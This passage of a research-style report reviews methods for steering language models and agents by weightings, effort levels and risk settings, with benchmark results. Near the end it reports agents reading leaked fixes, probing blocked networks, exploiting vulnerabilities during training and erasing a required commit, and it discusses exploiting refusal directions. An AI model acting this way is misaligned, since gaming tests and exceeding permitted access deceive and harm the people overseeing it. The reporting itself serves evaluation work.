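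Larger models were better at matching the size of the requested change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.46 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly improved, and the lowest median was 0.72, from Llama 3.3 70B. As in the worked example, this means the output moved about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one.

Some attributes tend to change together. When Llama 3.3 70B was prompted to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, it usually made the text more formal too. The model's steering error was 0.40 when the requested changes to both attributes were in the same direction and 0.54 when they were in opposite directions.

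Better prompts brought the size of the change closer to what was requested but did not reduce side effects. On Llama 3.1 8B, dropping the instruction to change nothing else and adding specific editing advice reduced miscalibration from 0.67 to 0.44. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* also tested stating the request on a scale from 1 to 10, which brought only a minor improvement.

Best-of-N sampling generates N responses and keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, the 8B model reached a steering error of 0.40, lower than any model achieved with a single attempt. The 8B model can therefore write responses close to the target, but it seldom does. Each doubling of N, up to 128, lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The method also requires an exact target and a way to measure each output, which a user who asks for "a bit more humour" doesn't supply.

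Chang and colleagues then trained the 8B model by reinforcement learning, with the squared steering error as a penalty. This experiment covered only reading difficulty and formality, and each training request named one of the two. The table gives averages on texts not used in training.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
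| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on the full error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full error beat picking the best of 128 attempts, but side effects rose slightly. The paper's text describes a fall to 0.121, but the table gives that figure for best of 128. The untrained model's low side-effect score is misleading, because that model copied the original text in 13 per cent of cases and edited lightly in many others, whereas the trained model never copied.

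Training on either part alone made the other worse, so a tester who reports only one could mistake a trade-off for an overall improvement.

After training, requests to move the two attributes in opposite directions caused no more side effects than requests to move them together. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model controls the attributes more independently. But the gap closed almost entirely because side effects on same-direction requests rose from 0.22 to 0.32, while those on opposite-direction requests fell only from 0.33 to 0.32.

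A model can also satisfy the formulas with odd rewrites. In one example, the trained model made a text less formal by adding adverbs and interjections, changing "after accusing" to "all like super angry at this guy". The formality score fell as requested, but sentences grew from 23 to 33 words and the text became harder to read. When Llama 3.1 8B compared originals with rewrites, its judgments matched the formulas' scores on 84 per cent of pairs for length, 73 per cent for formality and 67 per cent for variety of vocabulary. Guessing would match on 50 per cent, so a formality score is only a rough guide to what a reader would perceive.

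All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also found that control weakens as requests become more specific. However, no published study seems to have repeated the side-effects test on the leading models of 2026. Those models may well do better, though increasing model size did little to reduce side effects within the families tested.

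The requests in this test specify attribute levels, not weightings. If a user puts more weight on harmlessness, some loss of helpfulness is the trade-off they asked for and shouldn't count as a side effect. The measures can be adapted to weightings by using the scores of a specialist trained on the requested weighting as the target, and by counting side effects only in properties outside the weighting, such as length or factual accuracy.

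### Conflicting gradients and unreachable trade-offs

Models trained on weightings can also fail to reach some trade-offs between objectives. *Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, studies this problem for helpfulness and harmlessness and identifies two causes. In the "optimization gap", gradients for the two objectives conflict, and the model's behaviour becomes fragmented across weightings. In the "geometric gap", weighted sums cannot select trade-offs where the Pareto front bends inward.

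In the workshop paper's experiments, addressing only one of the two problems was not enough, and the warehouse example suggests why. A weighted sum gives the robot no incentive to learn D, even if its updates never conflict, and under the Tchebycheff rule, conflicting updates may still keep it from learning D. The paper then evaluates a method that combines meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly, with a scoring rule suited to the shape of the front.

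The geometric gap is somewhat puzzling for average scores, because a language model samples its words at random and can therefore fill in an inward bend by mixing behaviours, as the warehouse robot could. Asked a borderline medical question, it could refuse half the time and answer in full the other half. On average this may score as well on both objectives as a careful partial answer, but a person who receives one reply would probably prefer the careful answer. Averages hide this difference, so testers should look at individual scores at the middle weightings. Two separate clusters would show that the model is switching between extremes.

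### Hitting a requested level

Some users want a set amount of an attribute, such as an email that is slightly formal. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, treat this as reaching a target instead of maximizing a reward. With each reward R̂ᵢ scaled from 0 to 1 and a target level τᵢ for it, they minimize the average of

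Σᵢ wᵢ (R̂ᵢ − τᵢ)²

The weights here determine how much it matters to miss each target. If the target for complexity is 0.5, a weight of 0.9 means the model should stay close to medium complexity. In a weighted sum, the same weight would favor as much complexity as possible.

Pre-Control trains a small network to predict a response's final score from the language model's internal state partway through the response. As the model generates each token, the method adjusts that state to bring the predicted score closer to the requested one. On two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini, it hit requested scores significantly more often than the baselines. The predictor was trained on scores from a separate reward model, so the score levels are defined only by how that model rates responses.

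Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, give a clearer account of how to calibrate a control. Their system changes a model's internal state to make it express a trait such as sycophancy, with a strength setting that has no natural units. They proceed in four steps:

1. Run the model at several strengths on ten calibration questions and have another model, GPT-4.1-mini, score the trait from 0 to 100.
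2. Fit a curve that never falls as strength rises.
3. Read off the strength that should give the requested score, and mark any request outside the curve's range as unreachable.
4. Test that strength on ten new questions.

For sycophancy on Qwen3-8B, requests for 20, 40, 60 and 80 gave averages of 13, 37, 56 and 81. Across seven traits and three models, the average error was between 4.7 and 6.2 points. This error excludes unreachable requests, which made up 6 of 28 requests on Llama 3.1 8B and half on Gemma 3 4B. Each result is an average of 100 responses, so a single response could be much further from the requested value.

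In a later version of the Qwen system, reaching a score of 60 took a strength of 1.22 for one trait and 0.61 for another. The same strength can therefore have quite different effects on different traits. A developer could calibrate a weighting in the same way, by measuring the model's scores across the range of settings and relabelling the settings accordingly.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) also separate calibration from reach in *GenCtrl*. They call a level reachable if some request produces it, and a model controllable over a range if it can reach every level in it from nearly any starting conversation. They asked models for stories with a formality between 0 and 1. Qwen3-4B covered the full range after five examples and five rounds of feedback, with a median error of 0.09.

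Without examples or feedback, even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested formality by about 0.25. A model that always wrote at 0.5 would do equally well by that measure, although the Qwen model's writing did tend to get more formal as the requested level rose. Feedback sometimes made models overshoot, even when it gave both the requested level and the level they had produced. Results also depended on the task. Gemma 3 4B was poorly calibrated on formality but almost perfect when asked for a short string of a given length.

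### Numbers or plain instructions

A developer whose model follows instructions well might see no need for numeric weights. The developer can write "Keep it light, but don't joke about the diagnosis", which no weight on humour can express. *RealControlBench* (2026) compared prompting with methods that alter a model's internal state, in five areas including reasoning and tool use. No method was best in all five, prompting remained a strong baseline, and better control sometimes came with lower accuracy.

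Adverbs of degree do not provide a calibrated scale for steering a model. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to increase the share of working time that a team spends on innovation, using ten words from "slightly" to "drastically". The ten words produced only five different median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave a median of 50 per cent, while "moderately" gave a lower one, 45 per cent.

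The starting point often mattered more than the word. When the prompt put the current share at 75 per cent, all ten words led to 80. When it was 89 per cent, "dramatically" led the model to make no change in 29 of 30 runs, but "drastically" did so in only 2. A smaller effect near the limit is sensible, but users could hardly predict that near-synonyms would differ this much. Tabach did not compare the model with people, who might also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as the same.

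The model reproduced exact percentages perfectly, which is evidence for using numbers when they state the action itself. A weight of 0.7 on humour doesn't state the action, so the model still has to work out how funny to be. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026; a different Zhang) put settings such as "formality: 2/7" in prompts to Qwen3-8B. Each step up the scale should have raised the intensity, as judged by another model, by 1 point, but it raised it by only 0.32.

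One alternative to ordinary prompts is a slider that controls how strongly a phrase such as "in a formal tone" affects the text. The system compares the probability of each next token with and without the phrase, then multiplies the difference by the slider's value. Each step on the slider raised intensity by 0.61 points. Twelve people who tried to reproduce target texts matched an average of 3.6 of 4 requirements with this system and 3.3 with ordinary prompts. The system also had menus and highlighting, so the slider alone may not explain the gain. The judge agreed only moderately with three human raters.

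*UC-MOA* (2025) attributes part of the weakness of existing methods to language models' limited numerical reasoning. *MATO* (2026) found that prompting with weights, without training, produced good responses but spread the trade-offs poorly, whereas methods trained across weightings spread them smoothly but scored lower overall. MAESTRO's results suggest that a prompted model can cover the range of trade-offs well once it is trained to do so.

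Calibrating a request, whether in words or numbers, therefore requires measuring the model's response. *ColorRef* (2026) does this with words, choosing among three graded phrases according to how far each one moves the receiving model. For a single request, plain instructions are usually the better choice. Numbers are worth the extra effort when software sets the trade-off, or when users adjust it repeatedly and expect equal steps. The two also work well together, as in *DIAL* (2026), which lets users write an instruction and then choose how strongly the model should follow it.

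### A minimum test

The sweep, shuffling and specialist comparisons used for other policies also apply to language models. A language model needs some further checks:

1. **Separate the prompts and the judges.** Use one set of prompts to calibrate the dial and another to test it. Score the responses with at least one reward model that played no part in training.
2. **Include simple baselines.** Run the original model with the same weighting in its prompt, and again with a plain instruction such as "be funnier".
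3. **Find the smallest reliable step.** Use the same prompts at every setting and report the smallest change in weight that clearly changes the average score. If 0.6 and 0.7 give the same result, offer fewer settings.
4. **Measure what should stay the same.** Track length, accuracy, refusals and reading difficulty across the sweep. For rewriting tasks, also count outputs that copy the original.
5. **Check the amount as well as the direction.** Compare scores with those of specialists at several weightings, and report how many requested levels the model cannot reach alongside the error on the rest.
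6. **Reword the weighting.** Write it as percentages and as decimals, and swap the order of the objectives. If rewording moves the scores more than one step of the dial does, the steps are too fine.
7. **Ask people.** Show them pairs of responses to the same prompt from two settings, without labels, and ask which is funnier or more cautious. Report how often they are right for small and large gaps.

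The tester should repeat the calibration whenever the model changes, since an update can alter the meaning of every setting.

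## Steering language agents through long tasks

A coding agent may call its model hundreds of times in one job as it reads files, runs tests and edits code. The weighting the user chose at the start has to shape every call, even when a long record of tool output separates it from the latest step. If the user changes the weighting partway through, the agent's earlier choices limit what the new weighting can achieve.

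Suppose an agent can fix a bug in two ways. Patching the obvious place takes 5 calls and works 60 per cent of the time. Reading the whole codebase first takes 30 calls and works 90 per cent of the time. If the user deducts half a percentage point of success for each call, reading first scores 0.75 and patching scores 0.575, so the agent starts reading. After 20 calls, the user raises the deduction to 3 points per call. From a fresh start, patching would now score 0.45 and reading first would score 0. But the agent needs only 10 more calls to finish reading and fix the bug, so continuing scores 0.60 and is still better. If the user had made the change after 10 calls, the agent should have switched to patching. A test that expects every change of weighting to change the behaviour immediately would therefore fail an agent that was right to continue.

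### Training a model to a length or an effort level

The conditioned input that most users have met is a setting for how long a model reasons. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems that ended with "Think for n tokens", drawing n evenly between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

r = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |n − actual length|

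The reward for a correct answer therefore equals the penalty for missing the target length by about 3,300 tokens. A second version treats n as an upper limit. Wrong answers earn no reward, and correct answers earn more the further they stay under the limit, up to a maximum reward.

The average length came within about 3 per cent of the request on mathematics but was 20 to 40 per cent off on other subjects. These averages cover whole datasets, so answers that are too long cancel out answers that are too short. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the length doubled. At about 750 tokens, the exact version solved 41 per cent of problems across four mathematics benchmarks and the ceiling version solved 46 per cent, probably because a ceiling lets the model save tokens on easy problems. The test lengths, from 512 to 3,600 tokens, all lay inside the training range, so the experiments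 did not test held-out settings.

*BudgetThinker* (2025) also trains towards a token budget, but penalizes overshooting more than undershooting. Training moves from loose budgets to tight ones and ends with a mixture, so that the model doesn't forget the earlier budgets. Rewards based on length can lead to padding. *A Survey of Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes "length hacking", in which models lengthen their reasoning on hard questions by repeating themselves.

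A length is an attribute level, whereas an effort setting can be a true weighting. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, put an effort value b from 1 to 100 in the system prompt and subtracted this penalty from the reward:

penalty = min( C_max, k(b) × reasoning tokens / L ), where k(b) = k₀ exp( −(b − b_min)/τ )

L is a reference length, and k(b)/L is the penalty per token, so b sets the trade-off between accuracy and length. Training compares responses only with others at the same effort level.

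The exponential makes response length grow linearly with effort if each extra token raises the chance of a solution by an amount that shrinks as exp(−length/s), where s is larger for problems that benefit more from long reasoning. The best place to stop is where that gain equals the penalty for one more token, so each extra point of effort adds s/τ tokens. With τ = 25, raising the effort by 25 adds 2,000 tokens when s is 2,000 and 20,000 when s is 20,000. The same setting should therefore produce very different lengths on different problems. Consistent with this, responses at effort 100 averaged 11,400 tokens on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition and 86,100 on MathArena Apex, a set of much harder problems. One weakness of the formula is that once a response is long enough to reach C_max, further tokens add no penalty to discourage the model from continuing.

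| Benchmark | Solved at effort 25 (%) | Solved at effort 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight reasoning benchmarks, average | 67.1 | 76.3 |
| of which MathArena Apex | 25.3 | 65.6 |
| DeepSWE, long programming tasks | 66.0 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 82.4 | 90.6 |

The gains required about 2.5 times as many output tokens. More than half of the average gain on the reasoning benchmarks comes from MathArena Apex, and scores on the science questions in GPQA Diamond rose by only 1.3 points. Effort values of 60 to 80 gave most of the benefit with less than half the tokens used at maximum effort.

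DeepSeek-AI trained a model on a limited number of effort levels and reports that values in between also work. The method description does not list the trained levels, so readers cannot tell which points on the curves test this interpolation. The results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Across three scaffolds and two benchmarks, output length rose with every increase in effort. Accuracy rose overall, but with plateaus and dips.

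Other developers use the word "effort" for different mechanisms. Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning, while DeepSeek-V4 learned from specialist models trained under different length penalties. Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, gets its effort level from a system message and was penalized for each token during training, according to Raschka's *inkling architecture benchmark notes*. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes disclosure of training methods as partial. It summarizes the method for five open-weight model families, but not for Claude or GPT-5.6, the proprietary models it tests. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes what each level does, from "low", which skips thinking on simple tasks, to a top level with no constraint on depth.

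### What more effort buys an agent

Sun and colleagues ran eight models at several effort levels on two sets of exam questions and two sets of agent tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Model calls roughly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4, but the input cost more than tripled, from $0.17 to $0.60, because each successive call includes a longer history. An agent's input cost therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

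The lowest reasoning setting is not always the cheapest, because a model that reasons less may take more steps. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6-luna made 21.5 calls, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

Models also failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. When effort was raised from "high" to "xhigh" on Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved five tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved. But each agent task ran only once per effort level, and when Sun and colleagues repeated a different benchmark four times, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. The lost tasks are therefore much weaker evidence against raising effort than the cost increases are.

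Sun and colleagues' most important finding for steering is that effort changed what the agent did as well as how long it worked. The original SWE-Bench Pro leaves the correct fix in the repository's history. GPT-5.6-sol read the fix on 16 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75 per cent at xhigh. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, its success at xhigh fell from 77 to 59 per cent. A developer who plotted success against effort on the original benchmark would have mistaken some of this copying for better reasoning.

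An alternative to choosing a level in advance is to start each task at the lowest level and retry at the highest only if an outside check fails. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83 to 89 per cent and cut its cost by 17 per cent. The comparison favours retrying, because it allows two attempts at a hard task while the fixed setting allows one. Retrying also needs a reliable check, which many real jobs lack. Still, it works better than asking the model to pick a level from the task description, which had no consistent advantage over choosing at random.

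### Conditioning on risk

A user may care less about the average result than about the worst ones. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* trains a model to maximize the average reward of its worst responses. The model receives α, the share of responses included in that average, as an input. At α = 0.1 only the worst tenth counts, and at α = 1 the objective is the ordinary average. Training used α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the test used the values halfway between them. The table shows safety scores for a model with 70 million parameters.

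| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned on α | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| Specialist for each tested α | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One model trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| One model trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |

These settings were held out of training, and the conditioned model nearly matches the specialists. But so does the single model trained at 0.1, which cannot be adjusted. The differences among the first three rows are smaller than the spread between training runs, about 0.2. The rise from left to right is not evidence of steering, because the average of the worst 80 per cent of responses can never be lower than the average of the worst 20 per cent. Results on the toxicity task were similar. Only on film reviews did the conditioned model score clearly higher, by 0.90 to 0.79 at α = 0.8, with wide variation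 between runs. A separate test varied the input while scoring at one fixed α and found smooth changes in the worst responses, so the model does use its input. But on two of the three tasks, a cautious fixed model would have been enough for nearly everyone.

All of these tasks involve a single response, but an agent's risk accumulates over a run. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake, a run of 100 steps has a 63 per cent chance of at least one. A risk level for agents would therefore have to apply to whole runs, which take much more compute to sample.

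### Robots that take instructions in words

*MO-VLA* (Yang, Wu and Jing, 2026) conditions a simulated robot arm, which works from camera images and an instruction, on a weighting of efficiency against safety. A language model splits "Open the drawer carefully" into the task and a weighting of 0.3 on efficiency and 0.7 on safety. The weighting then rescales and shifts features in the small network that chooses the movements, while the large vision-language model stays frozen.

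They tested steering on one task, opening a drawer, with five words from "Rapidly" to "Precisely". Efficiency and safety rewards shifted steadily from one extreme to the other. At the extremes, they came close to the rewards of specialists trained on one objective. They also compared the conditioned robot with one trained only to complete the task. Of eight tasks, the conditioned robot succeeded more often on five, equally often on one, and less often on two. One of those two was opening doors, which it did 79 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for the other robot.

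"Safety" here means small, smooth movements, not avoiding people or breakages, so an arm that never moves would score very well. Training probably prevents this by also pulling the robot towards movements copied from demonstrations. But the table of success rates averages over weightings, so it cannot show whether the robot opens fewer drawers when safety has the most weight. Yang and colleagues did not hold out any weightings from training. Their tests also don't isolate the effect of how the weighting enters the network, because the version without that mechanism also lost its pretrained movement network, and the rival method used a different training algorithm.

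### Which limits users should not be able to move

Some developers also want users to be able to adjust safety rules. In controllable safety alignment, a 2024 approach, the developer trains a model to follow a safety policy written in its system prompt, and an authorized operator can edit that policy without retraining the model. A poison-control centre and a homework app could then use the same model with different rules.

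Results that Thinking Machines Lab published for FORTRESS, a benchmark that pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones that look similar, illustrate the drawback of a single rule for everyone. Claude Fable 5 scored 96 per cent on the dangerous requests but only 55 on the harmless ones, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36 and 98.5. Neither balance suits every user. However, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82 and 98, so better training can remove much of the trade-off without an adjustable setting.

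The objection to adjustable safety is that a policy able to serve every weighting must keep the behaviour that each extreme calls for. If users can set the weight on harmlessness to zero, training has rewarded the model for answering dangerous requests as helpfully as possible, and a user can get that behaviour by changing one number. In the LambdaMix experiments, a single weight made a large difference to harmlessness, and *MO-VLA* came close to matching specialists at both ends of its range. Such results count as successes in steerability research, but if a model's parameters are public, nobody can restrict who lowers the weight on harmlessness.

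Defenders of adjustable models can reply that fixed models keep harmful behaviour as well. *ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek et al., 2025) cites findings that refusals often depend on the first few words of a response and are largely controlled by a single direction inside the model. Attackers exploit both. A fixed limit therefore hides much of the behaviour without deleting it. This weakens the objection but does not answer it, because an attacker has to find a way around a fixed model's refusals, while an adjustable model comes with a documented setting for changing its behaviour. A direct test would train fixed and adjustable versions of the same model and compare how much work it takes to get dangerous help from each.

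Banerjee and colleagues propose a compromise that handles safety separately from the values users can adjust. They argue, rightly, that a weighted sum cannot enforce an absolute limit. To make the model safer, they fine-tune a copy on harmful answers, find the parameters that changed most, and subtract a multiple of those changes from the original. Users then set weights on sensitivity, empathy, a non-judgmental tone, truthfulness and helpfulness, and a smaller guide model applies these weights to each token, as in PARM.

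The paper describes hard constraints that rule out unsafe text, but subtracting parameters only makes such text less likely. The formula then multiplies the remaining probabilities by the guide's, and neither step sets a harmful token's probability to zero. Users can also set the weight on truthfulness to zero, which seems a mistake for a system meant to advise people in distress.

Users can reasonably be allowed to weight whatever mainly affects themselves and is easy to undo, such as cost, speed, length and tone. They should not be able to adjust how the agent weighs harm to other people, irreversible actions or honest reporting of what it did. Developers can also enforce some limits on agents outside the model. In the restricted version of SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol tried to look up answers online on 9 per cent of tasks at low effort and 68 per cent at xhigh, but the network rules blocked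 the attempts at every setting. Developers need to maintain such barriers. During training, DeepSeek-AI's agents exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities and extracted answers from a server that supplied software packages.

Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the effort setting also controls how far the agent goes before checking in with the user. At low effort, the agent tends to ask for context instead of using tokens to work something out. A user who raises the effort to get better code therefore has fewer chances to intervene. In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort rewrote a repository's history and removed a commit it had to preserve, while a lower-effort run passed. Permission to do something irreversible should not depend on the effort level.

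### What to show before calling an agent steerable

The developer should first run every task several times at each setting and report success alongside total compute, including the compute used to reread input. One run is not enough to distinguish a real loss from bad luck. The developer should also test more than one scaffold, name the settings used in training, and keep some settings out of training for testing.

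Total length and success are weak evidence of whether the weighting keeps its effect throughout a long job. A better test is to place the same choice early and late in the job, such as whether to run an expensive test, and compare how strongly the weighting affects it each time. If the effect fades, repeating the weighting in later prompts may restore it. To test a change made midway, the developer can use the same-position comparison suggested for the games, carrying over the files and remaining budget.

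Logs matter as much as scores, and should record how often the agent copies an existing answer, asks for help or takes an irreversible step at each setting. Safety tests need to cover the full range of settings. Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling's refusal scores at an effort of 0.99, which don't show how it behaves at the cheaper, lower-effort settings that many customers will choose. For any limit that the developer calls fixed, the tests should include the most extreme weightings, a change of weighting halfway through the task, and users trying to break the limit.
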